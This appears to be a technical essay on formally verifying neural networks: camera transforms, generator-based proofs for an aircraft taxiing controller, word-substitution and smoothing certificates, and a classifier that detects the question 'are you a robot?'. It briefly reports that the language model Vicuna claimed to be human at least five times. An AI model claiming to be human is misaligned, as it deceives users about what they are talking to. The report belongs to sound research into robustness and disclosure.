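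Unlike a proof about a rotated photograph, a proof over a cube covers every aircraft position in it, even where nobody has taken a photograph. But the cubes are in pixels, which are harder to interpret than the original positions in metres. If the aircraft keeps its sideways position and a runway edge moves from 2 to 3 pixels from the image centre, the distance to the runway has shrunk by a third, while a move from 7 to 8 pixels means it has shrunk by an eighth. The crossing test also needs a fifth coordinate, which is the product of two of the other four minus the product of the remaining two. A query that let all five vary freely would include combinations that no aircraft position produces.

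### What the formula leaves out

When the car's software divides readings by 8, an engineer can check that step of the specification against the code. A rotation layer models what happens in front of the lens, which no code in the deployed system performs, so the only way to check it is to turn a real camera and compare its pictures with the layer's output.

A picture rotated by interpolation will differ from one taken with a turned camera. Interpolation can only mix values that the first photograph recorded, whereas the turned camera measures the scene again, with new sensor noise and details that previously fell between pixels. Adding a small pixel box around each rotated picture would allow for some of this, but would make the region larger. The corners differ more, because turning a square picture by 10 degrees brings in about 7% of its area from outside the original frame. Cohen and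 colleagues' formula makes this area black, while Mohapatra and colleagues fill it by extending the border pixels outwards. A real camera would show more of the street there. The choice hardly matters for MNIST, where the background is already black, so tests on digits mostly hide this discrepancy.

Most of the results above also vary one thing at a time, although a loose camera on a sunny day changes angle, position and brightness together. DeepG can handle combinations, but its success rates fall, as the table shows, even though the permitted changes are smaller. Each further parameter multiplies the number of pieces, so splitting each of the six coordinates of a camera's position and orientation into ten would mean a million queries per picture.

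*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) varies all six camera pose parameters at once, by up to 1 degree in rotation and 1 millimetre in position, for networks that control a robot from camera images. It draws the displacements at random and gives a probabilistic guarantee. This guarantee is useful for a camera that drifts by chance, but it does not rule out a bad displacement that the sample missed.

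None of these formulas changes what is in the scene. A proof about a road sign turned by 10 degrees covers only images with the same tree behind the sign, the same shadow across it and the same weather. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of image noise and the small number of pixels among the limits of their method, and their runway also has no markings, surroundings or other aircraft. Real pictures taken from the positions in their cubes would differ in all these ways, so the method covers almost none of them.

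## A taxiing aircraft: a learned generator in place of a formula

A real runway has dashed lines, skid marks and changing light, and no formula can produce all of these from the position of an aircraft. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to draw the runway. (Sydney Katz led this study. Guy Katz led the one on ACAS Xu.)

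The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A neural network takes the camera image and estimates two quantities: p, the aircraft's distance in metres to one side of the centre line, and θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway. A fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, and that the controller guides it towards the centre. Both properties are easy to state in terms of p and θ. But the network receives pixels, so a query about the network alone would have to define which grids of pixels look like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the images a real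 system might encounter, and describes a learned generator as the state of the art.

### A network that draws the runway

The software shrinks each camera image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and adjusts the brightness to average 0.5. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 such images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The images cover positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees, along a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

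They used these images to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) with two parts, a generator and a discriminator, which are both neural networks. The generator takes a position, a heading and two random numbers between −1 and 1, and returns a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and estimates whether it came from the simulator or the generator. Training improves both in turn, until the generator's pictures are hard to tell from the simulator's. The two random numbers, called latent variables, account for differences between pictures that position and heading don't explain. These come mainly from the aircraft's distance along the runway, which determines where the centre-line dashes appear.

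Most verifiers need simple layers with ReLUs, so the team first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a plainer network with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy it. They connected the plainer network's output to the controller's input. The inputs to the combined network are p, θ and the two latent variables. As with the rotation layers in the previous section, part of the mapping from the world to pixels is now inside the network being verified. Working with four inputs instead of 128 pixels greatly reduces the number of boxes to check. Cutting each pixel's range into just two pieces would give 2¹²⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

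Katz and colleagues also tried training the plainer generator directly against the discriminator. This version seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. Such a generator makes verification easier because the controller has fewer kinds of picture to handle. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the generator is good, and someone has to check that separately.

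Even the better generator often produced pictures with artefacts when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1. The team therefore limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the proof, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. This excludes many meaningless points but could also exclude some realistic pictures. The loss was small according to the team's own measure of coverage, described below.

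### From steering angles to a safe taxi run

The proof divides the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce for any position and heading in the cell and any permitted latent values. The next position and heading then follow from a simple model of the aircraft:

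- new p = p + vΔt sin θ
- new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres.

Suppose a cell covers positions from 2.00 to 2.17 metres and headings from 3.00 to 3.47 degrees, and the verifier finds steering angles between −4 and −2 degrees. With a time step of one second, putting the smallest and largest values into the formulas gives a new position between 2.26 and 2.47 metres and a new heading between −1.0 and 1.5 degrees. The aircraft may now be in any cell that overlaps both of these ranges.

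To check the first property, the program marks every cell beyond the runway's edge as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeats this until there are no new cells to mark. The remaining cells are proved safe. They include every position on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards and probably too little time for it to turn. The result for these cells is inconclusive because the boxes overestimate where the aircraft can go.

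To check the second property, the program starts with all cells on the runway whose heading is within 10 degrees of straight and follows them forward in time. The set of cells that the aircraft might occupy shrinks for 16 seconds, then stops changing. The aircraft stays within this final set, which is a small region around the centre line.

The proof holds even if the picture changes arbitrarily from one step to the next, including in ways that no row of painted dashes would produce, because the range of steering angles for each cell covers all permitted latent values. But the training images cover 200 metres of runway, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds. The guarantee that it stays near the centre after that depends on the rest of the runway looking the same.

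### Learned fog

The taxi generator draws a whole scene from scratch. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start from an existing picture x, as in local robustness, and use a generator G to change it. Their region contains the pictures

G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) for every latent vector z of length at most δ.

Two further networks compute μ(x), the average change for this picture, and σ(x), how much the change typically varies. If G is trained on pairs of clean and foggy pictures, for example, it learns to add fog, and z controls the fog's details. Wu and colleagues then join G to the classifier and use a verifier to check whether the label stays the same for all permitted z.

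Generators like this usually end in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a brightness between 0 and 1. A verifier built for ReLUs cannot represent this smooth curve exactly. Existing methods enclose the curve between two straight lines, but they cannot proceed if the verifier returns a false counterexample that lies between the lines but off the curve.

Wu and colleagues tighten the lines only where such a counterexample occurs. For example, if a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4, the straight line between the ends of the curve, from 0.5 to 0.982, is a valid lower bound. At an input of 2, the line is at 0.741 and the curve is at 0.881. The verifier might therefore return a counterexample with an input of 2 and a pixel brightness of 0.75, which the real generator cannot produce. The method then adds a bent line joining the two ends of the curve through the point (2, 0.881).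 This line never rises above the curve and rules out the false counterexample, and the verifier tries again.

This procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, adds detail only to the few sigmoids that matter, instead of all 784 in an MNIST generator or all 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 one. The gains were moderate. For one pair of networks and sheared (slanted) digits, the largest provable δ rose from 0.139 to 0.157 on average, and the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. For fog on CIFAR-10 images, δ rose from 0.273 to 0.287.

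The following table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images the verifier proved robust to some of the learned changes.

| Images | Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

This does not show that the classifiers cope better with fog than with rotation. Unlike an angle, δ has no physical unit, and because it is multiplied by σ(x), the same δ can mean a different amount of change for each picture and each generator. Someone has to look at the pictures to judge whether fog might reach δ = 0.2. A formula is the better choice where one exists, as it does for rotation and brightness.

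The word "real-world" in the title also needs qualifying, because Wu and colleagues used existing computer code to make the changes in their training images, including the fog. Their generator therefore learned to imitate that code, and the fog from either may not closely resemble fog in front of a lens.

### The competition's generators

Three benchmarks in the annual verification competition use learned generators. One, from Wu and colleagues, tests a digit classifier on sheared digits. Another, LinearizeNN, reuses the taxi network and checks whether its output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear model. The permitted output therefore depends on the input. The older query format could not express this, so the proposers added connections that carry the inputs through to the network's output.

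In the third, cGAN, a generator takes the distance from a car to the vehicle ahead and four latent variables, and produces an image of the view from the car's camera. A discriminator then estimates the distance from that image. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, each query restricts all five inputs to small ranges, and the verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays within a slightly larger range centred on the same distance. The benchmark contains no controller. A proof shows that the discriminator's estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, which would also happen if both networks had learned the same mistake from the same training images.

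The 2026 edition has 21 queries for eight networks with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. The pictures are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and some of the networks are vision transformers, which have a more complicated design than the taxi generator. The time limits total six hours, or about 17 minutes per query on average. The CIFAR100 benchmark allows 100 seconds per query, although its networks have 3,072 inputs. This difference suggests that a query with few inputs can still be hard if the network is large.

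Five of the seven tools in the 2025 competition entered this benchmark, as did 11 of the 13 in 2026. They included α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in both years. The 2026 entrants also included SobolBox, which looks for counterexamples by sampling and whose positive answers are not proofs.

More latent variables would let a generator produce more kinds of image, but each one multiplies the number of pieces to check, just as each extra camera parameter does. The taxi generator has only two latent variables, so it can represent little of the variation in weather, shadows or other traffic.

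### What the camera sees

The main objection to all this work is that the proof covers only images the generator can produce, while the aircraft will act on images from its camera. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only as strong as the generator.

The taxi generator has four inputs, so its pictures form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Noise in a real camera changes every pixel slightly and independently, which almost always moves a picture off that surface. If only pictures the generator can produce exactly count as covered, nearly every real picture is uncovered, even for a very well trained generator. It is more useful to ask how far real pictures lie from the surface, and whether the controller responds to them as it does to their nearest neighbours on it.

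Katz and colleagues measured the first part. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce and recorded the Euclidean distance. Their recall metric is the share of training images whose closest match is within a given distance. This metric clearly distinguished the good generator from the one with mode collapse. For the good generator, even the worst match only had one of the runway's edge lines at a slightly wrong angle.

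Each of these distances is exact up to the verifier's tolerance. But the measurement used the same simulator images that had trained the generator, so it establishes nothing definite about new images, including any from a real camera. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day for future work.

Even when the distance is small, the proof extends to the real picture only if the query includes a margin, so that the verifier considers every picture within some distance r of a drawn one. The proof would then cover each real picture that lies within r of a picture drawn for the same position and heading. Katz and colleagues mention combining their generator with pixel noise as a next step. This would bring back 128 inputs, one for each pixel, although each could vary only slightly. If sensor noise changes every pixel by 0.01, the total distance is 0.01 × √128, or about 0.11.

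The generators used by Wu and colleagues come with a theoretical result about coverage. If a generator's average error over all possible data is small enough, then with high probability every real changed picture is within a small distance β of one that the generator can produce with a short latent vector. But we can only estimate that average error from a sample. The result also doesn't guarantee that the generator can produce the real picture itself, so the proof would again need a margin, this time of size β.

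### Doing without the generator

Another approach skips the pictures and limits the network's errors instead. Suppose the taxi controller's estimate of p is never off by more than 1 metre, and its estimate of θ by more than 5 degrees. The steering angle then differs from the ideal one by at most

0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 5 = 2.94 degrees.

If both errors are constant and point the same way, the aircraft settles where this extra steering cancels out, 2.94 / 0.74 ≈ 4 metres from the centre line. The equations of motion are linear for small angles, so one can show that errors which vary over time make the worst case only slightly larger. An aircraft that starts straight on the centre line therefore stays within about 4 metres of it, well inside the 10-metre limit.

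A condition like "within 1 metre and 5 degrees" is a perception contract, an idea Astorga and colleagues developed in 2023. The contract divides the safety argument into two parts. The first is a proof that the aircraft is safe whenever the contract holds, which involves p, θ and the equations of motion but no images. The second is the claim that the camera and network together satisfy the contract. This claim can be tested without a generator, on photographs from a real aircraft whose position is known from other instruments.

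Testing the second part gives evidence and, under certain conditions, a statistical bound. If 10,000 independently chosen pictures all satisfy the contract, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pictures from the same source violate it. A 40-second run at ten pictures per second uses 400 pictures, so the chance that at least one violates the contract could still be as high as 12%. A single bad picture would rarely push an aircraft off the runway, but errors tend to come in groups, because a problem such as low sun spoils several pictures in a row.

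As with the image datasets, the bound applies only to the source of the sample, so a bound calculated from pictures taken on dry summer days does not cover a wet runway in November. The generator approach has the same weakness, but a contract makes it easier to notice in use. Whenever another instrument, such as satellite positioning, shows that an estimate is off by more than a metre, the aircraft has left the conditions of the proof. There is no equally simple test for whether the generator could have produced a given picture.

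### A network that defines "stop sign"

A generator produces the pictures that a property covers. One can also let a network decide whether a given picture is covered. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider use the example of a car that must slow down when it sees a stop sign. They propose training a separate network g to detect stop signs and proving, for the driving network f:

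for every picture x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. The verifier treats f and g as one large system with a shared input, so existing tools need few changes. They adapted Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses.

They tested a simpler property on classifiers for handwritten digits and German road signs. Whenever a detector for one class gives a positive result, the classifier must output that class. For digits, the verifier timed out once and found counterexamples in every other case. It proved the property for all the road sign classifiers.

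The second result is surprising because the query covers every possible picture of 16 by 16 pixels, including pure noise. A classifier and a separately trained detector, with only three layers of five neurons, never produce the forbidden combination of outputs for any of these pictures. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution is the reason. But the property would also hold, whatever the classifier does, if the detector never gave a positive output. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the detectors, so it doesn't rule this out.

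A specification network can also exclude noise. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to restore it, and limited the property to pictures that the autoencoder restores closely. These are usually pictures like those it was trained on. Without this condition, the verifier often returned noise as a counterexample. The two counterexamples they show with the condition look much more like digits.

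A specification network can be wrong in two ways, with different consequences. If g mistakes a red billboard for a stop sign, the property requires the car to slow down for a billboard. A car that correctly drives on fails verification, and the verifier returns the picture. Wu and colleagues regard such counterexamples as useful, because a person can look at one and see which network is at fault. (If the car does slow down, though, the proof succeeds and certifies needless braking.)

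If g fails to recognise a stop sign covered in snow, the property does not cover that picture. The car may drive past the sign and the proof will still succeed, with no counterexample to reveal the omission. A generator that never produces snowy images causes the same problem. The danger is greatest when f and g fail on the same inputs, so Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design.

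If the proof shows that f slows down whenever g detects a stop sign, then f can miss only stop signs that g also misses. If g misses 2% of the stop signs on a certain road, f misses at most 2% of them. The proof is worth doing, rather than just testing f directly on the same photographs, when someone has already tested g much more thoroughly than a manufacturer could test every new version of f. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide such reference networks. After retraining f, a manufacturer would then have to repeat only the proof, without again photographing thousands of stop signs in snow, at night and behind branches.

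## Words: synonym lists and balls around word vectors

A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. For example, no word lies exactly halfway between "good" and "great". Before a network can process a sentence, software uses a table to replace each word with its vector, a fixed list of typically a few hundred numbers. Training on large amounts of text produces these tables and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

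The embedding function e therefore turns a ten-word sentence into a sequence of ten vectors. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words, each position can hold only one of 50,000 vectors, and every other point corresponds to no word. A word is like the window switch in the pump room, but with 50,000 settings instead of two.

Suppose we want a review classifier to give the same answer when someone slightly rewords a review. Some researchers draw an ε-ball around each word's vector and hope that words with the same meaning lie inside. Others start with a finite list of allowed substitutes for each word, then enclose the substitutes' vectors in a box or another simple shape.

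### A word, three substitutes and an opposite

The example below uses invented two-dimensional vectors to show how these regions behave. The classifier computes the score x₂ − x₁ + 0.35 and labels a word favourable if the score is positive. It classifies all five words correctly.

| Word | Vector (x₁, x₂) | Distance from "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.5, 0.6) | 0 | 0.45 |
| nice | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.65 |
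| great | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| decent | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| bad | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.42 | −0.15 |

Suppose the synonym list for "good" contains "nice", "great" and "decent". The smallest box around these four words runs from 0.3 to 0.9 in x₁ and from 0.2 to 0.9 in x₂. It also contains "bad", which is not on the list. A verifier will therefore reject the classifier even though it classifies every word correctly, and any classifier that passes must classify "bad" as favourable.

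A ball around "good" is no better. It needs a radius of 0.45 to include "decent", and at that size it also includes "bad". At a radius of 0.3, the ball contains no word except "good", so a proof over it covers only the original sentence.

The convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around the four allowed words, does not contain "bad". The lowest score in the hull is 0.15, at "great", so the proof succeeds here. The hull is easy to compute in two dimensions, but Casadio and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute precisely in many dimensions.

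Another option is to rotate the axes. If an extra layer first computes x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, the value of x₂ − x₁ is between −0.2 and 0.3 for the allowed words and −0.5 for "bad". A box around the allowed words in the new coordinates therefore excludes "bad".

### How many sentences a list allows

Since the lists are finite, we could in principle run the network on every permitted sentence instead of using a region. With five substitutes at each of ten positions, each position has six options, including the original word, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sentences. Checking a thousand per second would take about 17 hours.

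Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the variants of IMDB film reviews when each word had up to eight substitutes. The median review had 10³¹ variants, and the highest count for any review was 10²⁷¹. A verifier can check all of a review's variants in one pass by using a region that contains them.

Enumeration is still possible if only a few words may change. Allowing at most two swaps in the ten-word sentence leaves 1 + 50 + 1,125 = 1,176 variants.

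### Proofs over balls

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input, which the weighted sums and ReLUs of simpler networks never do. The verifier therefore has to bound a product xy when x lies between l and u, and y between l′ and u′. Neither x − l nor y − l′ can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives

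xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′.

The right-hand side is linear, so the verifier can pass it on to the next layer. A similar step gives an upper bound.

Shi and colleagues trained small transformers on Yelp reviews and on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and let one word's vector move within a ball. For a one-layer network on Yelp, the largest radius they could certify averaged 0.483. They also tried the whole vocabulary to find the nearest real word that changes the network's answer, which was 1.005 away on average. With three layers, the average certified radius fell to 0.072, while the nearest such word was still 1.090 away on average. All these averages come from ten test examples.

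If only one word can change, trying every word gives the exact answer, so the ball is unnecessary. The ball becomes useful when several words can change, but its radius alone doesn't tell us which words it contains. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still uses a ball around each word, and argues that a proof relieves concern about synonym substitutions within it. That is true, but the proof doesn't cover synonyms outside the ball.

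Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, replaced the bounds with zonotopes, shapes that record which uncertainties two numbers share. Suppose x = 0.5 + 0.2a and y = 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.1b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Separate intervals put x between 0.3 and 0.7 and y between 0.2 and 0.8, so y − x could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. A zonotope records that both numbers contain the same 0.2a, which cancels in the subtraction, so the range narrows to −0.1 to 0.1. Their tool, DeepT, certified radii 28 times larger on average than the best earlier ones.

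DeepT also handles synonym lists, and was the first tool to certify transformers on long sequences in which each word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Proofs over lists

Jia and colleagues put a box around each word's substitutes and used interval bounds, which keep only a minimum and a maximum for every number in the network. They also trained the network to keep those bounds tight. During training, the network learns a layer like the one that turned the axes in the example. Certified accuracy is the share of examples that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. On IMDB development reviews, it was 72.5% with the learned layer and 52.2% for the best network of the same kind they could train without it.

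*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows only a few swaps per sentence. Boxes around the words cannot express this limit, because together they include sentences in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues instead treat the whole sentence as one long vector s. If d₁ is the effect on s of one swap, and d₂ the effect of a swap at another position, then the sentence with both swaps is s + d₁ + d₂, the midpoint between s + 2d₁ and s + 2d₂. To cover up to two swaps, they therefore take the convex hull of s and the points s + 2d for every possible single swap. They don't need to construct the hull, because running its corners through the first layer gives the necessary bounds. The corners overshoot the substitutes' vectors, so they usually don't match any word.

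The table shows what both teams achieved with small networks. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. AG News contains news items on four topics. Each typo replaces one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

| Data | Permitted changes | Robust after ordinary training | Robust after training on the bounds | Accuracy on unaltered text |
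|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | any number of listed words | 0.1% | 74.2% | 89% → 81% |
| SNLI | any number of listed words in the second sentence | 2.3% | 72.7% | 83% → 79% |
| SST | up to 3 synonyms | 69.8% | 76.5% | 84.8% → 81.7% |
| SST | up to 3 typos | 10.3% | 73.1% | 79.8% → 74.2% |
| AG News | up to 2 typos | 65.1% | 87.1% | 89.5% → 87.6% |

The robust shares for IMDB and SNLI are what Jia and colleagues could prove with interval bounds. For the other rows, Huang and colleagues ran every permitted variant, up to 1.4 million per sentence. Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, so 2.3% is a poor guide to how robust the ordinary SNLI network is. A search for harmful substitutions failed on 40.5% of the SNLI examples, so the true share is between 2.3% and 40.5%. For the specially trained IMDB network, it is between 74.2% and 75.0%.

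Testing a network by searching for inputs that fool it can greatly overstate its robustness. Huang and colleagues trained one network on typos that an attack program had found. Its accuracy on SST was 74.9% when attacked by the same program, but only 25.8% under exhaustive checking. Such attacks missed, for example, the typo "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times", which changed the verdict from negative to positive.

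Computing the IMDB certificates for a thousand reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But the certificates cover only texts made by replacing words in place. Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions for future work, and almost half of the words in their vocabulary have no substitutes.

### How the meaning still changes

Training word vectors on context can place opposites near each other, because opposites often appear in similar sentences, such as "the food was good" and "the food was bad". A common fix is counter-fitting, which uses dictionaries of word pairs to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. When Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted vectors, the number of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with a slight loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

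Jia and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors only to choose each word's substitutes, which are its eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance. Their network starts from ordinary vectors, so the box can still contain a word that counter-fitting excluded from the list.

A neighbour of a word's neighbour also may not be similar to the original word. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, which would make the network robust automatically. But chains of neighbours linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allow only one swap per position and choose substitutes based on the original word.

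Whether a word swap is harmless also depends on the task. Changing "good" to "best" leaves a film review favourable, but Casadio and colleagues point out that it can change whether one sentence entails another. For example, "the team played a good match" entails itself, but it does not entail "the team played its best match". A synonym list that suits sentiment analysis can therefore produce wrongly labelled examples when reused for inference. Casadio and colleagues note that only some studies address this problem.

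To remove unsuitable swaps, Jia and colleagues used a language model, which estimates how likely a piece of text is. They allowed a substitute only if it lowered the log-probability of the word and the six words on either side by no more than 5. If these are natural logarithms, the new text may be up to about 150 times less likely than the old. The filter rejects words that make no sense in context, but "bad" fits in most places where "good" does, so the method still relies on the counter-fitted vectors to keep opposites apart.

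The filter tests each swap with all other words unchanged. For a ten-word sentence with five candidates per word, it makes 50 checks, but the certificate covers 60 million sentences. Jia and colleagues print some combinations that an attack found. One changed a "creepy guy" you can't "get past" to a "terrifying buddy" you can't "get last". Another changed "bad cliched writing" to "wicked corny writing", and "wicked" can be a compliment.

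Many of these combinations are garbled and cause at most false alarms, but any that reverse the meaning are wrongly included inputs. Running the language model on whole sentences would catch more of both kinds, but it would have to score each combination separately, and the region was meant to avoid that enumeration.

### Random substitutions in place of a region

Randomised smoothing uses only real words, so it avoids the meaningless points between them. Ye and colleagues applied it to synonyms in 2020 with *SAFER*. *SAFER* makes many copies of a sentence, randomly replaces words in each copy with similar ones, runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label. The classifier with this vote is called the smoothed classifier.

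The certificate works because each word swap can change the vote only by a limited amount. Suppose the method replaces each word with a random choice from ten similar words, and the sets for a word and its permitted substitute always share nine of the ten. If someone swaps one word, the random choices for the old and new words can be paired so that they agree 90% of the time. After two swaps, the randomized copies of the original and altered texts match in full at least 0.9² = 81% of the time, so the swaps can change any label's share of the vote by at most 19 percentage points.

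If "positive" is the label for at least 75% of all possible random copies, its share stays at or above 56% after any two swaps, which is still a majority. Three swaps could lower a 75% share by 27.1 points, to 47.9%, so the certificate covers at most two swaps.

The method cannot run every possible copy, so it estimates the positive share from a sample. If 790 of 1,000 copies come out positive, we can be 99% confident that the true share is above 75%. The remaining 1% is the risk that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate, not the share of permitted rewrites that change the answer. If the certificate is correct, no permitted rewrite changes the answer.

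Casadio and colleagues give 0.01% as a typical risk of error for probabilistic verifiers, but the text-smoothing studies they list use risks between 0.1% and 5%, with 5,000 to about 30,000 samples. At 5%, around fifty in a thousand certificates could be false. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. The deployed system therefore has to run this vote for every input, and the result from its sample can occasionally differ from the full vote.

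Smoothing needs only the classifier's answers, so it works for networks of any size or design. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a large pretrained transformer, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Its method reached certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

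Although SAFER substitutes real words, the same paper criticises it for linking many unrelated ones through its random substitutions, much like the chains that joined "good" to "bad". Gaining some robustness lowered SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

### Certificates for large language models

*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, including ChatGPT-3.5. It takes substitutes from WordNet (a database of synonyms), specialist word lists and neighbouring words in a vector space. Its tests cover sentiment, news topics and school mathematics problems. They use 1,000 altered copies of each input, or two million copies for a dataset of 2,000 examples.

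A CluCERT certificate with a radius of three covers the texts produced by replacing up to three words with permitted substitutes. Substitutes taken from neighbours in the vector space can again include opposites, which matters most in the mathematics problems. If Ann has five more apples than Ben, changing "more" to "fewer" changes the answer. If the list allowed that swap, a certificate would guarantee the same answer to both problems, and that answer would be wrong for one of them.

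Language models read text as tokens, which are often parts of words, so a specification could also define the texts it covers by counting changed tokens. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such measures. Hamming distance counts replaced tokens, with a typical limit of one to five, and Levenshtein distance also counts insertions and deletions. These measures don't require a synonym list, but they also don't measure meaning.

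*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tests language models on coding tasks with one-word changes, such as "max" to "min", that should change the program. A model that gives the same answer to both versions has failed, but a robustness certificate for all texts within one changed word would require the answer to stay the same.

A count of tokens also depends on how software splits the text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) explains that several token sequences can produce the same string, although standard training uses only one of them. "Unhappy" might be a single token or "un" followed by "happy". Typed text always gets the standard split, but someone who can send tokens directly can choose another. This changes the model's input without changing a letter, and a certificate for word substitutions doesn't cover it.

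Some later versions of smoothing also allow inserted, deleted and reordered words, but they still limit the number of changes. "The film bored me" and "I nearly fell asleep watching it" express much the same opinion but share no words. A limit high enough to allow changing the first into the second would also allow "The film thrilled me", which expresses the opposite opinion and differs from the first sentence by one word.

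## Sentences: regions around paraphrases of "Are you a robot?"

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector, and it can place two sentences with the same meaning close together even if they share no words. A region of these vectors could therefore represent a meaning, while a synonym list covers only word swaps. Casadio and colleagues tested how well this works, and their study is still the most detailed measurement of the embedding gap.

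Casadio and colleagues' main example is the question of whether a chatbot is human. New laws and bills forbid chatbots from misleading people about this, but users can ask in countless ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" The researchers told the language model Vicuna to answer all such questions with a fixed sentence, but it did so for only 58% of them and claimed to be human at least five times. They propose instead that a small classifier read each message first. If the message asks about the chatbot's identity, a fixed rule answers it.

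### Two datasets and a small classifier

The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 English sentences. In 2,720 of them the user asks whether the system is human, 680 are ambiguous, and 3,400 are about something else. Casadio and colleagues count the ambiguous ones as positive, since an unnecessary disclosure does less harm than a missed one. Their second dataset has 2,917 questions from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. The filter should catch the medical ones so that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice. They cover many different complaints, whereas the robot sentences are many wordings of one question.

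The embedding function e has two main steps. Sentence-BERT, an encoder with 22 million parameters, turns a sentence into 384 numbers. Principal component analysis then reduces these to 30, keeping the directions in which the sentences vary most. The reduction makes verification faster and more precise, but it erases any difference between two sentences that lies only in the discarded directions. The classifier takes the 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 units, two outputs and about 4,200 weights. It correctly labels 93.6% of the robot test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones.

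The verifier checks only this classifier. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, explain that encoders are too large for verifiers, giving as an example the language model BERT, which has 110 million parameters. A query that included the encoder would also need a region over the encoder's own input, a sequence of word vectors, and all the difficulties with synonyms would return.

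ANTONIO is also the name of their Python library, which generates the sentence variants, draws the regions, trains the classifier and writes the ONNX and VNN-LIB files. Queries produced this way have been in the annual verification competition since 2024 as the safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues still list for 2026.

### A box around seven sentences

To build a region, ANTONIO starts with one positive sentence and changes it by fixed rules. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", the six word-level rules can give:

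| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete a word | Can u tell if you are a chatbot? |
| Repeat a word | Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot? |
| Negate a verb | Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? |
| Change singular or plural | Can u tell me if you is a chatbot? |
| Change the word order | Can u tell me if you are chatbot a? |
| Change the tense | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? |

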